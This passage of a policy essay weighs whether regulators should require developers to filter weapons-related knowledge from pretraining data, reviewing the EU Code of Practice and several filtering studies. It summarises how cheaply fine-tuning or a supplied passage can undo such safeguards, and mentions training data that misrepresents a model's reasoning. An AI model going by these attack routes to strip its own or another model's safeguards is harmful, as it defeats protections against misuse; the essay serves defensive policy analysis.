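6. techniques that provide quantitative guarantees about behaviour;
7. ways to make networks of AI agents safer, such as identification for models;
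8. other emerging methods.

A signatory can choose from this list or use other measures. If refusals and output filters keep the risk acceptable, it does not have to change the training data.

The Code also illustrates the first item narrowly, with data that could give a model bad tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. The item's general wording covers weapons-related knowledge, but the Code doesn't mention it there.

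The Code sets no separate deadline for any of the eight safeguards. A company only has to finish assessing them before release, months after it could last have changed the pretraining data. The assessment must include testing the safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning, and the testing must be more thorough the more the company's case for safety depends on them.

Two passages in the Code could still make filtering more than an optional example. First, a signatory has to take its release strategy into account. A company that publishes its weights can't rely on filters around the model, because any user can switch them off. It would need a safeguard inside the model, and data filtering is one of the few options. Second, the Code's recitals say that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, so filtering could become expected if most leading companies adopted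 it, as it could have under SB 1047.

### Why do rules leave the data to the developer?

Timing partly explains why the rules don't require developers to filter weapons knowledge out of training data. California's legislators debated SB 1047 in 2024 and the EU published the final Code in July 2025, but the two most relevant public experiments on such filtering didn't appear until August 2025. The Commission also defines a model's lifecycle as starting at pretraining, after the developer has chosen its data.

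Training data is also harder to inspect than security. An official can check security by asking to see the register of devices and trying to copy a file. But nobody can read all of GPT-6 Astra's training text, which came to more than 10 trillion tokens according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies are also reluctant to let outsiders look at their data, because of competition and copyright claims.

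Requiring developers to filter training data also carries risks. The same papers may help a vaccine developer and a terrorist, so a crude filter makes the model worse at useful work. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that a developer may discover only at the end of a long run that its filter failed, and may have to retrain the model from scratch. A regulator that had required the filter would share the blame.

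### Does filtering work?

The most thorough public test is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full data and some on filtered versions. Each run took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations by the usual approximation, less than 1/400 of the EU threshold.

The researchers first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 papers on biology that could be misused. They then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. The strong filter removed all of these documents, which made up about 8% of those used in the main stage of pretraining. A more selective version, used for the last 50 billion tokens, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which put the harmless ones back in the training data. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute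 as training.

The filtered models scored much lower on tests of the target subjects. In a test format that made it harder to guess from the answer choices, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models protected only by post-training methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge, but it quickly undid the post-training protections.

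These were weak models, and O'Brien and colleagues tested them with multiple-choice questions on a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The filter also stopped working when the model was given a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might provide. A post-training method that disrupts the model's handling of dangerous subjects helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

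Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a model from scratch. Its accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over chance:

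(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

The filtered model lost nothing significant in general knowledge, code or science. But the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, and Anthropic described its size only as "medium". Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the removed knowledge. They found that adding a second classifier, which had scored best on artificial examples, made the filter useless on real data. This is a good reason to test a filter on a small model before relying on it.

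#### The results from 2026

Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a mostly harmless article could stay in the training data. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which addresses the worry that a model has to understand a danger to avoid it.

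Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, report the same trend with model size but found the effect of filtering much less durable. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering made the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, clearly worse at predicting viral proteins and no worse at others, although a single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all of the ability for about $80.

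Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone could also reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for under $100 of computing. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text may be the real obstacle, since the collection they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. That expense offers some protection against an amateur, but little against a government or a well-funded group that has just stolen a frontier model.

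Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing a whole field of science can produce a lasting safeguard, while removing toxic text or a very narrow topic does not. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents but can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost any text. If so, the Code's example is an odd one, because the evidence for filtering is weakest for data that teaches bad tendencies. Hacking is even harder to filter, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

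The studies show that the choice of training data affects what a model knows, with little loss of its other abilities. They don't show that filtering would stop a determined thief, or how well it works at the scale of a frontier model. Filtering looks useful as a backup to good security.

### Do developers filter voluntarily?

Some rules do require safeguards to be built into training. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier companies use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. Fortune reported that when OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, the company said it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". But Casper and colleagues cite a study that found the filtering ineffective.

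Recent disclosures are less detailed. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a general filtering process and the removal of personal information. Elsewhere, OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment partly through the composition of the pretraining data, but doesn't explain what it changed. It is more specific about the other two kinds of safeguard, which include encrypted checkpoints and monitoring of all work in which Astra uses tools.

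The EU requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, but this reveals little about safeguards. In its summary for Astra, OpenAI states that it filtered the text "for quality and safety" and tried to remove illegal content. It does not mention dangerous science, most of which is legal to publish. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card of June 2026 reports "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", which is too general to show whether the filters targeted information about nerve agents or just spam.

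So an outsider can't tell whether either model was trained on the papers that these experiments removed. Biderman's 2025 description of the large companies is still fair: "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

Commercial pressure may also discourage filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove low-quality text, and finds that with enough computing power, using no filter can work best. Safety filters have a different purpose and often remove much less text, but a team used to keeping everything will need a good reason to use one.

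### Would a filtering rule freeze an immature technique?

Recent research supports a case against requiring a particular training method, because better methods can appear within months. If a legislature had read the studies of August 2025, it might have ordered developers to remove hazardous documents from training data. Later that year, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) described a method that keeps the data but confines the unwanted knowledge to certain parameters, which the developer can later delete. One training run then gives the company both a full model for trusted users and a safer one for everyone else. Within six months of the August studies, Rathi and Radford had shown that removing tokens worked far better in their tests than removing documents. A company bound by the law might have had to use the worst of the three methods.

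A legal requirement could also give a weak filter undeserved credibility. Removing every document that contains a few forbidden words would satisfy an inspector, even if the model still learned the subject from other sources. Anthropic has long made this objection to detailed state standards, and it applies especially strongly here.

The chairs of the Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it on a fixed schedule, such as every two years, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduced. Regular updates would help only a little, because two years is a long time in this field.

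But a rule could leave the method open and require the developer to record, before pretraining, which dangerous subjects it considered, what data it removed or kept, how it tested the effect, and why. A company that decided not to filter could say that it relied on security and output filters instead. It would find that decision much harder to justify if it planned to publish the model's weights.

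The Code already treats security in a similar way. Its appendix states an objective for each measure, and a company may use a different measure that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change to the AI Office. Signatories also have to describe their training data in general terms, list their safety measures and state the limitations of each, but they do this in the report at release. Asking companies for a short account of the data decision when they notify the office of a large run would make part of that work happen several months earlier. The office could keep the account confidential, which would address most of the worry about trade secrets.

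Security is an imperfect comparison. Anyone can state the objective of encryption and check whether a company has met it, but nobody can yet say how limited a model's knowledge of virology should be, or measure that knowledge before training. A company could therefore carefully document a bad decision, and the regulator might have no grounds to reject it.

That is a real weakness, but I would not call it fatal.
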